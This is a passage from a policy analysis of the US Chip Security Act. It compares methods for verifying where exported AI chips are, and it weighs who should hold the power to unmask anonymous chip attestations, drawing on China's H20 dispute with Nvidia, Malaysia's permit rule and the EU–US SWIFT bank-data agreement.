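In October 2026, CSET published the most systematic comparison of the available methods. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, including satellite positioning, network mapping and signal timing. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria, as the chapter on Nvidia noted. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

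Replica servers like those in the Super Micro indictment could defeat a weak check. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. An inspector reading the labels over a video link could easily miss such tampering.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed, calculating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. The result holds across many sets of assumptions, but the researchers constructed every scenario, and there is little experience of using signal timing against real smugglers to check the model against. Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal timing has "serious limitations" and that inspections remain useful for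 following up leads. Feldgoise also thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling signal timing would deter.

CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets all four criteria. The Act would let Commerce accept less, including a company's written confirmation, which could be based on the kind of inventory software that CSET found insecure. On-site audits would only have to be "periodic". Rehman points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating items first, and that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason.

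The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the March version would require ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. That seems very little for a worldwide system. If a million chips were checked daily and one in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, there would be 1,000 such failures a day. Most would be fixed during the time allowed for repairs, before they reached BIS, but smugglers would have that time too.

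### What an opening would need

The Act doesn't provide for anonymous chips, but the June text doesn't rule them out. A mechanism has to show whether somebody has diverted a chip, and it could do this without revealing the chip's identity until a check fails. If Commerce alone could then unmask the chip, that would fit the rest of the Act well and suit investigators' needs.

The United States can rarely recover a chip that has reached China, so the chip's identity is mainly useful for finding the buyer and stopping its next order. Speed matters because if several holders take six weeks to agree to unmask a chip, the buyer may already have received another shipment.

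Commerce must also keep the unmasking secret from the suspect, because a smuggler who learns that one chip has been unmasked can disconnect all the others. US authorities already value secrecy, and Reason describes the trackers they hide in chip shipments. The Act's reporting procedure could alert the operator, because a supplier that has to check a silent chip will probably begin by asking the operator what happened. If Commerce could unmask chips before anyone contacted the operator, it could decide which cases to investigate quietly.

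Finally, a state that shelters diverted chips can't have a veto, because it may be the final buyer or profit from the trade. Even a friendly government could take months to answer, and one of its officials might warn a local company.

Even after identifying a chip, Commerce would need other governments' help to recover it abroad, because it cannot send American police into a warehouse in another country. Tech Policy Press argues that meaningful use of location data requires reliable international cooperation. This is true for recovering chips and arresting smugglers abroad, but less so for preventing the next diversion, since Commerce can refuse a buyer's next licence by itself.

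An opening also helps little when the chip has not moved. A Chinese company might rent computing time on a chip in an approved data centre, and the chip's identity and location would both be correct. The June text directs Commerce to look for mechanisms that can detect illegal access as well as diversion, but the mandatory checks cover only diversion. The regulator would need to get the customer's name from the cloud company, because the chip does not contain it.

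### The case for sole control, and its price

Commerce already decides who may buy these chips, so it can seem natural for Commerce to check what happened to them too. Every additional holder could leak an investigation or slow it down. Having one holder also makes it clear who is responsible for a mistake. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast made the underlying case that if the United States exports such chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them.

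This argument assumes that the US government will always want to investigate, but a sole holder can also block every opening by doing nothing. As Faisal notes, Washington still allows case-by-case sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation older than Blackwell. A president who wanted a trade agreement with Beijing could tell Commerce not to investigate certain buyers, and nobody else would have a share with which to do it.

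Foreign owners have the opposite worry, that Commerce will look too often and for too many reasons. The Secretary could add any country to the destinations of concern, and could later require stronger mechanisms. The June text would neither direct Commerce to require a kill switch (a means of disabling a chip remotely) nor forbid one. However, lawmakers have narrowed the bill's aims. The May 2025 version would have required Commerce to study ways of verifying what chips compute and of altering illegally acquired chips. It also allowed for mechanisms to serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate. The June text contains none of these provisions, although the government would collect information from more companies under it.

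Intelligence use is harder to rule out. A record of who operates which AI chips in every foreign country would interest any intelligence service, and the June text does not restrict the record to export enforcement or keep it from other US agencies. The confidentiality rule it takes from the 2018 law mainly limits disclosure to the public. These gaps do not show that Commerce plans to share the record, but a foreign defence ministry deciding whether to buy American chips has to consider what the law would permit under a future administration.

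Some buyers may therefore go elsewhere. The bill's sponsors evidently see this risk. The June text requires Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year and allows it to waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. The Congressional Budget Office also expects BIS to deny more export licences under the Act, which would directly prevent some sales.

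Allies have their own reason for distrust, because the Act would cover their chips but not chips in the United States. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. Chow (2026) reported in July that Beijing had already denounced the bills, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Commerce could reassure allies by asking less of them than of riskier buyers, but it could also tighten their requirements during an unrelated dispute.

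Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that signal timing protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. That reasonably describes a single check, which gives only a rough distance. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole Act, because Commerce could add the name of each chip's user to its records.

The Fund's better argument is that location checks would let BIS safely approve more exports. Without them, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, or approve more and accept large-scale smuggling. The June text offers some support, since it would have Commerce recommend ways to make export rules more flexible for countries whose chips have security mechanisms. But Commerce would not have to adopt those recommendations, so an ally would have to accept the checks first, with no guarantee of easier access later.

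Under sole control, neither a foreign government nor an independent American body can block an opening, and much of this dispute treats these two features as one. Export enforcement gives good reasons to deny foreign governments a veto, but much weaker reasons to deny one to an independent American body. A judge or inspector on call could approve an opening within hours and keep it secret, and the host state would still have no veto. Foreign owners would remain exposed to the United States but would have some protection against searches that nobody had to justify. Officials would lose a little time and have to put their reasons in writing.

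### The five questions applied to Commerce

If Commerce held the only share, it could open any attestation or block its opening by itself. With a complete record of locations and users, it might seldom need to open one. Companies could delay an investigation by using all the time they have for repairs. A host state could not stop an opening, but it could keep auditors out of a data centre.

Commerce could compel any company in the supply chain to provide information, although a foreign reseller that needs nothing from the United States might ignore the demand. Commerce answers to the president. The law requires it to consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy on the rules, but gives them no veto over unmasking a particular chip.

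Commerce would learn of every opening and could tell other agencies, but it would have no duty to tell the chip's owner or the host state, even after an investigation ended.

No other body would take over if Commerce stopped running the system. Commerce could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and an analysis of its reasons, and a later Congress could repeal the Act. An ally that relied on the system to keep smuggled chips from its own rivals would have no share with which to continue it. Rehman wants to require Commerce to keep the record of chips, partly because the record could help verify a future treaty. But the other parties to the treaty would have to trust a record that the United States had compiled alone.

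## The host state as holder: China's and Malaysia's responses to US chip controls

Under the Chip Security Act, a host state would have no say in which chips the Commerce Department identifies. It would still control the sites where the chips run, the networks that carry their signals and the ports through which smugglers move them. China and Malaysia have used that control differently. China discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips after its regulator raised concerns that Nvidia could track the chips. Malaysia has tried to stop smugglers but complains that Washington gives it too little information to do so.

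### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. On 31 July 2025, soon after the Trump administration lifted an effective ban on its sale, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia. It told the company to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The CAC said that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It did not name the experts or give technical evidence.

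Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, posted that August, the company defended monitoring software that runs "with the user's knowledge and consent" but rejected any control built permanently into the hardware.

Signal timing can be used to check a chip's location without a backdoor or kill switch, as Transformer points out. Nvidia could therefore truthfully deny having a backdoor, while the CAC had reason to worry about tracking. The allegation of remote shutdown is more serious, and the CAC offered nothing to support it.

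A denial about today's chips also does not limit what Nvidia can put in its future firmware or sales terms. Sixteen months later, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. Those customers will know about the software, but their consent means less if they could lose their supply of chips by refusing it. A Chinese official who distrusted Nvidia in 2025 would probably see the requirement as confirming that distrust.

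### What Beijing told companies to buy

The summons itself carried no penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is trivial for Nvidia. The greater threat was losing the Chinese market. In 2023 the CAC reviewed the American memory-chip maker Micron and failed it within two months, which forced some operators of critical infrastructure to drop its products. The dispute led to direct talks between the Chinese government, the US commerce secretary and the Senate majority leader.

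In Nvidia's case, the Chinese authorities put pressure on the buyers. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) and *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) describe the first two steps below. Global Trade Alert (2025), which monitors trade restrictions, lists the others.

| Date | Reported instruction or restriction |
|---|---|
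| August 2025 | Avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work |
| September 2025 | Stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip, and cancel orders |
| November 2025 | Use no foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres |
| January 2026 | Restrictions on buying the H200 |
| May 2026 | Restrictions on importing the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming chip |

These measures are less well documented than the summons. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, and Global Trade Alert describes each measure as "reportedly" in force. If the reports are right, the restrictions soon went far beyond the chip the CAC had complained about.

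Security was probably not China's only motive. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned of foreign backdoors and recommended Chinese chips for people in sensitive posts. But restrictions on a gaming chip also help Chinese chipmakers find customers, and Global Trade Alert lists a reported rule from December 2025 that requires chipmakers to use 50 per cent domestic equipment. Beijing might have rejected Nvidia's chips even if nobody in Washington had proposed tracking them. If so, offering China an opening share might not have changed its decision.

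In 2026 two Chinese spokespeople likewise objected to the US controls as a whole and did not ask for a role in checking chips. In July Liu Chang, the Chinese embassy's spokesperson, responded to the Chip Security Act and two related bills by telling the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", as Chow reported. In November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a Chinese university that had reportedly obtained H200s despite US controls. According to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, was not aware of the case and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far. On 3 December Mao called China's position "consistent", according to 新京报 (Beijing News), *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026).

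### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025, two weeks before the CAC summoned Nvidia, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone who exports high-performance US AI chips, or moves them through the country, needs a permit and must give 30 days' notice. The ministry said this would "close regulatory gaps" while it considered adding the chips to its list of strategic goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). Malaysia acted under American pressure, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

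The legal text is narrower than the announcement. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the rule relies on a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers unlisted goods that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, exporters must give notice only if they know or have reason to suspect such a use. An exporter who sends chips to a Chinese cloud company could therefore argue that the rule doesn't apply. The text is broader than the announcement in another respect, because it covers advanced AI chips from any country. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.9 million), and an individual faces up to ten years in prison.

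Customs has publicised two large seizures, both at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. In June 2026 it seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October it seized 30 more, declared as electric components, and linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. Because the shippers had lied about the goods, neither case shows whether an honest exporter would need a permit. At eight chips per server, a common number, the two seizures total about 800 chips, a tiny fraction of the estimated smuggling into China.

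Still, the host state has customs officers who can open shipments, and they caught something that attestation would have missed because these chips were in transit.

Malaysia knows much less about chips that stay in the country. It requires no licence to import them, and data centres do not have to reveal who uses them, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's importers. He told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, The News International, 2026).

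Malaysia is partly responsible for this gap, since it could require import licences itself. An American list might also be incomplete. The servers seized in October came from another Asian country, and a US export filing would not necessarily show where they went next. But the request shows that Malaysia wants more identification of chips, which China objects to.

Malaysia's permit rule did not prevent further American restrictions. In November the Commerce Department announced that chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries would need licences, to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Malaysia's rule applies only when a chip leaves the country, so it does not cover remote use. Two days after the announcement, Johari was still asking US officials what the new rules required,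 according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

### What a host state wants from a share

A host state wants to know when a foreign government investigates something on its territory. Teoh's account of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips, shows how little foreign governments may tell the host. Singapore complained that it had "received limited information or assistance" from US counterparts in its own investigation in 2025. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that neither the United States nor Singapore had made a formal request.

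Malaysia also wants to protect its companies, including those that have done nothing wrong. YTL Power lost about an eighth of its market value in the week of 10 November, as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed. An investment banker told Teoh that once the United States begins investigating a company, "no lender will touch you". A leaked unmasking could do similar damage, even if it cleared the chip's owner.

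Secret sites need protection from the location check as well as the opening. Tech Policy Press warns that a tracking system could broadcast sensitive locations. Holding an opening share would not let the host prevent this, because the landmark servers measure a chip's distance before any holder sees a request. To protect a military data centre, the host would have to exempt its chips from the checks or keep the timing data under its own control.

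Finally, a share would give Malaysia bargaining power. Anwar has promised to enforce export laws but refuses conditions that would stop China from investing or producing chips in Malaysia. If openings required Malaysia's agreement, it could offer to cooperate quickly in return for easier export licences. The United States would then have to worry that Malaysia might delay unrelated openings during a trade dispute.

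### What it can do without one

A host without a share can ban the chips, as China reportedly did for some uses, or block the signals between chips and landmark servers. Transformer cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks near major data centres, and a host could refuse to allow any on its territory. If the nearest landmark is 1,500 km away, a reply takes at least 10 milliseconds and shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark, an area that may include a forbidden country. If a regulator treated such replies as failures, every chip in the host state would look suspicious, and the regulator would still not know which had moved.

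A host state that bars inspectors removes the main alternative to signal timing. The exporting state can respond by refusing new licences, so threatening to bar inspectors works best for a country that can manage without the chips.

China can withstand US chip controls better than Malaysia because it has its own chip designers, although Transformer wrote in 2025 that Huawei was far behind its American competitors in quality and scale. Malaysia depends on foreign suppliers for a large part of its recent growth. Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of approved investment in the first half of 2026, and bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new ones had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. On 6 December, Anwar called the US restrictions worrying but under control, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*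 (2026). Staying open to Chinese chipmakers gives Malaysia a possible second supplier, but one that is unlikely to replace Nvidia soon.

### Smugglers behind a veto

A host that can block openings may use that power to protect smugglers or its own purchases, so export enforcement can't give China a veto over every chip that responds from its territory. But it is not always clear which state should count as the host. Suppose a chip licensed for Malaysia responds from China. The signature is anonymous, so nobody knows before opening it that Malaysia was the approved destination. The designers could solve this by putting the chips sold into each country in a separate group with its own opening key. Anyone checking the signature could then tell that the chip belongs in Malaysia, but not who bought it. Malaysia could hold a share of its group's key wherever the chips turned up, and China would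 hold none. This would reduce privacy somewhat, because each group would be smaller.

China's share would then cover only chips licensed for China. The United States has reasons to investigate even those chips. The US rule on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Chinese recipient to screen its remote users, and China could protect a recipient that broke this condition.

Malaysia's conduct gives some grounds for both trust and caution. Police opened an inquiry into chip diversion in April 2025, before the permit rule existed, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports. But on 10 November 2026 Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said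 it was checking with customs whether any chips had left. Malaysia told its data centre operators to stop dealing with Megaspeed and six related companies only after Washington blacklisted them. Malaysia may have been protecting a valuable industry or may simply have lacked information, but in either case an investigator waiting for its share would lose time.

### Veto, notice, later objection or an independent body

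The designers could give the host a veto by splitting the opening key in two, giving the host one half and dividing the other among the remaining holders, so that no opening could happen without the host. A state as suspicious as China would probably accept nothing less, because this is the only arrangement that lets a state keep every chip anonymous. That is too much power to give the host if the goal is to enforce export controls.

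A right to be notified has far smaller drawbacks. One careless official could leak advance notice to the smuggler, so it would be safer to notify the host a day or two after an opening. The exporting state would already have the buyer's name, and the host could still alert customs or search the warehouse. Notice also helps the investigation, because only Malaysian officers can seize a chip in Malaysia. The holders could enforce the duty to notify by withholding their partial decryptions until the investigator has deposited a sealed notice with a delayed delivery date.

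A right to object afterwards would let the host state argue that unmasking a chip was unjustified. A review panel could then order the investigator to delete the identity, forbid its use in imposing a penalty, or suspend further requests. This would help a company wrongly suspected of smuggling, but it would do little for a military site, because a rival intelligence service could still use what it had learned.

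An independent body in the host state, such as a court or an audit office, could hold one share in a 2-of-3 scheme, with the Commerce Department and an outside trustee holding the others. The body could take part in an opening but could not block one, since the other two could proceed without it. It could also start an opening itself, and would need only the trustee's support if the Commerce Department was not interested. This would give Malaysia part of what it asked for in December, provided that the keeper of the sales record agreed to look up the buyer.

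The body's independence would depend on whether it could refuse an order from its own government. Outsiders would have little reason to expect a Chinese body to do so in a dispute over national security. In Malaysia, a law protecting the body's staff and budget might make its independence credible, but neither country's record shows how such a body would behave. The role Europe obtained in US access to bank data is better evidence than either case.

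Prompt notice and a right to object would meet most of the interests that a host like Malaysia has expressed, with little burden on investigators. Giving the host an independent share of the power to unmask would also protect against an exporting state that abuses its power or loses interest. Under a treaty, the host may also be the state under inspection, in which case the rules may have to exclude it from the vote.

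### The five questions applied to China and Malaysia

Neither China nor Malaysia can open an attestation today. China can demand documents from Nvidia, and Malaysia could make its data centres report their chips and customers. Either government would get only a chip number if it held a share of the key but had no access to the sales record.

China and Malaysia can both block unmasking in practice by cutting network links or forbidding operators to run Nvidia's software. China has already shown that it will give up some chips, but Malaysia could lose its supply of new ones within weeks if it blocked unmasking.

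US law cannot compel the Malaysian government to use any share it holds, but Washington can withhold export licences until it does. US pressure was already behind Malaysia's permit rule. Because Malaysia depends so heavily on US chips, it may have little choice about using a share. The same pressure works less well on China.

Notice that a chip had been unmasked would pass through ministries, customs and the police, any of which could leak it. The News International suggests that Malaysia might use importers' names to track shipments in a public registry, which would reveal what anonymous attestation is meant to hide.

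If a host with a veto left the scheme, nobody could open attestations from its group unless the chips received a new key. In the 2-of-3 scheme, the Commerce Department and the trustee could still open them together. Either way, the chips would stay in the host state, and the exporting state could punish the departure only by withholding new chips, software updates and repairs.

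## A company between two governments: US access to SWIFT bank data

Since 2010 the US Treasury has needed a European agency's approval to obtain bank records that SWIFT, a Belgian company, stores in Europe. This is probably the closest working example of dividing the power to identify people among a company, a government that wants the data, and the jurisdiction where the data is stored. The arrangement has also run long enough to show how often the European side refuses.

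SWIFT, a cooperative owned by banks, carries the messages in which one bank tells another to make a payment. By 2015 it was handling an average of 32 million messages a day for more than 11,000 institutions. A message can contain the names, account numbers, addresses and national identification numbers of the payer and the recipient. Someone who can search these messages can identify an account's holder, much as someone with the sales record can use a chip's number to identify its buyer.

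### How Europe gained a say

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages for its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, which remained secret until three American newspapers revealed it in June 2006. At the time, SWIFT kept all relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, so the Treasury could demand the American copy without asking anyone in Europe. In 2007 the Treasury published promises about how it would use the data. A reviewer appointed by the European Commission later found that it was keeping its promises, but Europe still had no say in which data it took.

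On 1 January 2010, SWIFT split its network into a European and an American zone. An order for data in the United States could no longer reach messages stored only in the European zone. The European Commission (2010) proposed a long-term agreement with the stated purpose of continuing the programme with data stored in the EU.

EU governments had already signed an interim deal on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. It was to apply provisionally from 1 February 2010. In January, Parliament's leaders agreed to ask the Council, which represents the governments, to suspend it. The Greens/EFA group, which had requested this step, insisted in its press release *EU-US bank data transfers* (2010) that "Parliament must not be bypassed". Parliament refused its consent in February, and the Council had to end the deal "forthwith",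 according to the notice quoted in Statewatch's *EU-USA*.

Parliament's leverage depended on both the new treaty and the new storage arrangement. Without the Lisbon Treaty, the governments could have kept the interim deal in force over Parliament's objections. If SWIFT had not split its network, the Treasury would have gone on using the American copy even after Parliament rejected the deal. The two sides negotiated again, Parliament consented on 8 July, and the new agreement took effect on 1 August. For almost six months after the February vote, no agreement gave the Treasury access to messages stored only in Europe.

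### The procedure in the 2010 agreement

The text of the agreement, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement between the European Union* (2010), sets out this procedure:

1. The Treasury serves an order on SWIFT under US law, which it can do because SWIFT also has a presence in the United States. The order must identify the data as clearly as possible, justify the need for them, be as narrow as possible and exclude payments within the Single Euro Payments Area.
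2. At the same time, the Treasury sends a copy and any supporting documents to Europol, the EU's police agency.
3. Europol checks "as a matter of urgency" whether the order meets those four conditions, and tells SWIFT when it does.
4. Europol's confirmation makes the order legally binding in the EU as well as the United States. SWIFT must then supply the data.
5. SWIFT sends the data directly to the Treasury and logs the transfer.
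6. Treasury analysts search the data. For each search they must record existing evidence that links the subject to terrorism or its financing.
7. Independent overseers can examine any search as it happens or afterwards, ask for more justification, and block it if it appears to break the rules.

A Treasury request to SWIFT lists countries and types of message, usually for a four-week period, and does not name the people whose payments the Treasury wants to see. Europol approves this bulk transfer, but only the overseers see whom an analyst is looking for.

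Unmasking one chip is like running a single search of the SWIFT data. Europol's approval is more like letting the Commerce Department copy a month of sales records for several countries. A holder of an opening share would have more control than Europol, because each partial decryption helps unmask only one attestation. But if a regulator had to unmask 9,600 chips to find 400 missing ones, the holders would be approving something close to a bulk transfer.

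| Body | Power under the agreement | Nearest role in unmasking a chip |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Requests data and searches them | Investigating government with a share |
| Europol | Approves or refuses each bulk transfer | Holder from the host's side |
| SWIFT | Supplies the data | Keeper of the sales record |
| Overseers | Query or block single searches | Independent holders, each with a veto |

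SWIFT must make a bulk transfer once Europol has approved the American order, so the arrangement is in effect a 2-of-2 scheme with a compelled third party. In return, the agreement treats a company that obeys an approved order as having complied with European law on the transfer. Without that protection, SWIFT could face an American order to hand over data and a European law against doing so. A foreign distributor that kept chip sales records would probably want the same protection.

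Unlike the holders in a threshold scheme, the overseers may block a search too late. A Treasury analyst can run a search before an overseer has looked at it, and may already have seen the answer by the time the overseers block it. The Treasury passes nothing on until the overseers have finished.

### An approver that did not refuse

Europol (2011) told the European Parliament that it had received eight requests in the first eight months and approved all of them. It had asked the Treasury for more written information in five cases. It had missed its 48-hour target six times, and one check took 16 days. Europol attributed the delays to its care in examining the requests.

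Europol's own data protection inspectors, the Joint Supervisory Body, visited in November 2010 and found that the US requests were often too general and abstract, yet Europol had approved each one. EDRi's *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards* reports that Alexander Alvaro, the member of Parliament in charge of the file, accused Europol of "rubberstamping". Alvaro also said that the approvals seemed to be based on unrecorded oral requests.

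Europol replied that the agreement allows some abstraction in requests, because the Treasury has to show a link to terrorism only when it searches the data. That is a fair reading of the text, but the request must also be as narrow as possible. Europol could not tell how much data each request would produce, because it never sees the data and the Treasury did not disclose the volume. Europol had to judge from lists of countries and message types whether a transfer was too large. The supervisory body doubted that narrow requests were compatible with the programme. In 2013 it called the balance between proportionality and the transfer of massive data sets, "mostly of non-suspects", a matter for legislators, according to Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement*.

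The most recent published review appears to be the sixth, the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). It covers the three years to November 2021, in which Europol received 33 requests and approved all of them. The dates it lists show that Europol approved 29 of them the day after they arrived. Europol never had to ask for more information, although the average request had grown from 56 pages in the early months to 136. One approval in August 2019 apparently took a month, but this may be a misprint, since the report records no notice of delay.

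Approving 136 pages in a day may be less careless than it looks, because much of the material probably repeated the previous month's. The EDPS (2019), the EU's data protection supervisor, examined six consecutive monthly requests when it inspected Europol's checks, and called for the changes from one month to the next to be easier to see. According to the Commission's review, the Treasury had improved its documents over the years, largely in response to Europol's questions, so an agency can influence the requests it receives even if it never refuses one.

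A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the applicant is careful or the approver is lenient, and the same is true for courts that grant nearly every application. The 2010 inspection is better evidence. Outsiders read the requests, found many of them too vague, and saw that Europol had approved them anyway, which shows that Europol's check was weak at the start. It is harder to tell whether the check became stronger later, because the Treasury's requests also improved.

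### What Europe received in return

Europol also has a reason to approve the Treasury's requests. The agreement requires the Treasury to share information that may help European investigations, and lets European authorities request searches of their own. They made 15 such requests in the first six months, or fewer than three a month, and 508 in the three years that the sixth review covers, or about 14 a month. Europol itself initiated 52 of the 508.

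The Treasury's answers to European requests contained 47,845 leads, each a summary of one relevant transaction. The Treasury volunteered another 10,884. Almost half of the leads from all searches went to Europol, which now uses the programme for every terrorist incident it helps investigate. If Europol refused the Treasury a month's data, it would make its own investigators' work harder.

The Commission recognised this risk and said that Europol's cooperation with the Treasury on terrorist threats must remain separate from its checks on requests. But the same agency does both, and the Commission praised Europol's knowledge of terrorism as a qualification for judging requests. That knowledge is useful, since an approver without it could only check whether the paperwork was complete. A court or data protection authority advised by Europol might have had the same knowledge with a smaller stake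 in the result.

For chips, a similar exchange could make a host state more willing to approve requests. Malaysia, which wants importers' names, might agree to quick openings in return for the buyer's name and any evidence of smuggling. This would help enforce export controls, but it would protect an honest data centre owner less, because the Malaysian holder would miss out on information each time it refused a weak request.

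### The overseers refused more often

Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches in the three years. The overseers checked every search within one working day, queried 697, and blocked 114, or about one in 260, because the search terms were too broad. That is a small proportion, but the analysts knew that somebody would read each justification, which may have discouraged worse searches.

SWIFT appoints three of the overseers, who work full time, and the European Commission appoints one. SWIFT must obey in the procedure itself, so it has more influence through the people it appoints. The overseers also check European requests, and 44 of the 508 did not go ahead because they had too little information to show a link to terrorism.

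Outside checks on this system are more limited. The joint review team selected 20 searches at random and found nothing wrong with any of them. If one search in 100 had broken the rules, a sample of that size would still have contained no violations about 82 per cent of the time. The result makes widespread abuse unlikely but is weak evidence against occasional abuse.

The review also found that a message an analyst has opened, even for a few seconds, counts as "extracted" and has no fixed deletion date, whereas the Treasury must delete unused messages after five years. The EU team received no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete extracted messages, although the Treasury was working on a technical fix. Unmasking a chip raises the same problem, because the investigator will still know the chip's identity even if the suspicion proves groundless.

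### Parliament's second attempt, in 2013

In 2013 press reports based on leaked documents alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, had direct access to SWIFT's payment messages. If this was true, the NSA did not need the Treasury's requests or Europol's approval. On 23 October the European Parliament voted 280 to 254, with 30 abstentions, to call for the agreement to be suspended. Its *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013) acknowledged that Parliament had no formal power to start a suspension. Parliament could only remind the Commission and the Council that they would need its consent for future agreements.

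The Commission did not suspend the agreement. Malmström (2013) replied in *Statement By Commissioner Malmström On The European Parliament's Resolution*, on the day of the vote, that the Commission had no indications of a violation but was still waiting for further written assurances from the United States. Members of Parliament had complained that no EU country had opened an investigation, without which nobody could establish the facts. For the sixth review, the US Treasury repeated that no US agency had collected messages from SWIFT in the EU outside the agreement, an assurance that may well be true but comes from the government under suspicion.

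Parliament could therefore veto the arrangement before it began but had almost no control over whether it continued. A host state that agrees to a scheme for unmasking chips could end up in the same position if its consent is needed only once. To keep its influence, it could insist that the scheme expire unless its legislature renews it. After its first five years, the 2010 agreement instead renews automatically each year unless one side objects.

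### Where the records are stored

Where SWIFT stored its data mattered more than Europe's formal legal authority over the company. SWIFT was Belgian throughout, but Europe gained a say over the Treasury's requests only after the Treasury lost access to a copy of the data in the United States. This happened because SWIFT decided to reorganise its network, not because the Treasury made a concession.

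The location of the sales record would matter in the same way for chips. If Commerce has a complete copy in Washington, a foreign holder of an opening share cannot stop the department from studying an owner's purchases. If the only record of later resales is in Malaysia, Commerce must ask for each lookup.

Where attestations are stored also matters. Landmark servers run by an American company could send every encrypted identity to the United States, where investigators could ask to have one opened at any time. A server in the host state could instead keep the attestations there and release one only when an investigator gives a reason, but the host could then delay an investigation or delete the evidence.

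Storing data locally also protects them only until they are transferred. The Treasury keeps each month's messages for up to five years, so if Europol had refused one month's request, analysts could still have searched messages from earlier months. This made refusal less harmful to the United States but also less effective. To reduce such transfers, the Council asked the Commission in 2010 to propose a system for extracting the relevant data on EU territory, but the sixth review still describes bulk transfers to the Treasury.

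### Allies with a common target

The European Union and the United States were allies, and both wanted to find terrorists. Neither expected the searches to expose its own military programme. Even so, the European Parliament rejected the first deal, and the two sides took almost six months to replace it. Rival governments negotiating over who can unmask an AI chip would have less reason to compromise.

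Export controls on chips are somewhere between the two. Malaysia and the United States both want to catch smugglers who lie to customs, but Malaysia also earns money from Chinese customers whom Washington wants to exclude. Malaysia might therefore approve an opening that concerned a smuggling ring and refuse one that threatened a large local data centre. The SWIFT case is not evidence about the second kind of request, because the searches targeted suspected terrorists, whom no European government had an economic reason to protect.

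Under a treaty, the state asked to approve an inspection request would often be the one suspected of a violation. Offering China leads about its own violations would give it no reason to approve. Europol's record of approvals therefore cannot show that a rival would approve requests.

SWIFT also differs from Nvidia in that it belongs to its customers, thousands of banks in many countries that rely on it to keep their messages confidential. A cooperative of chip owners might keep the sales record more confidential than Nvidia would, but some of its members might be smugglers.

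### The five questions applied to SWIFT

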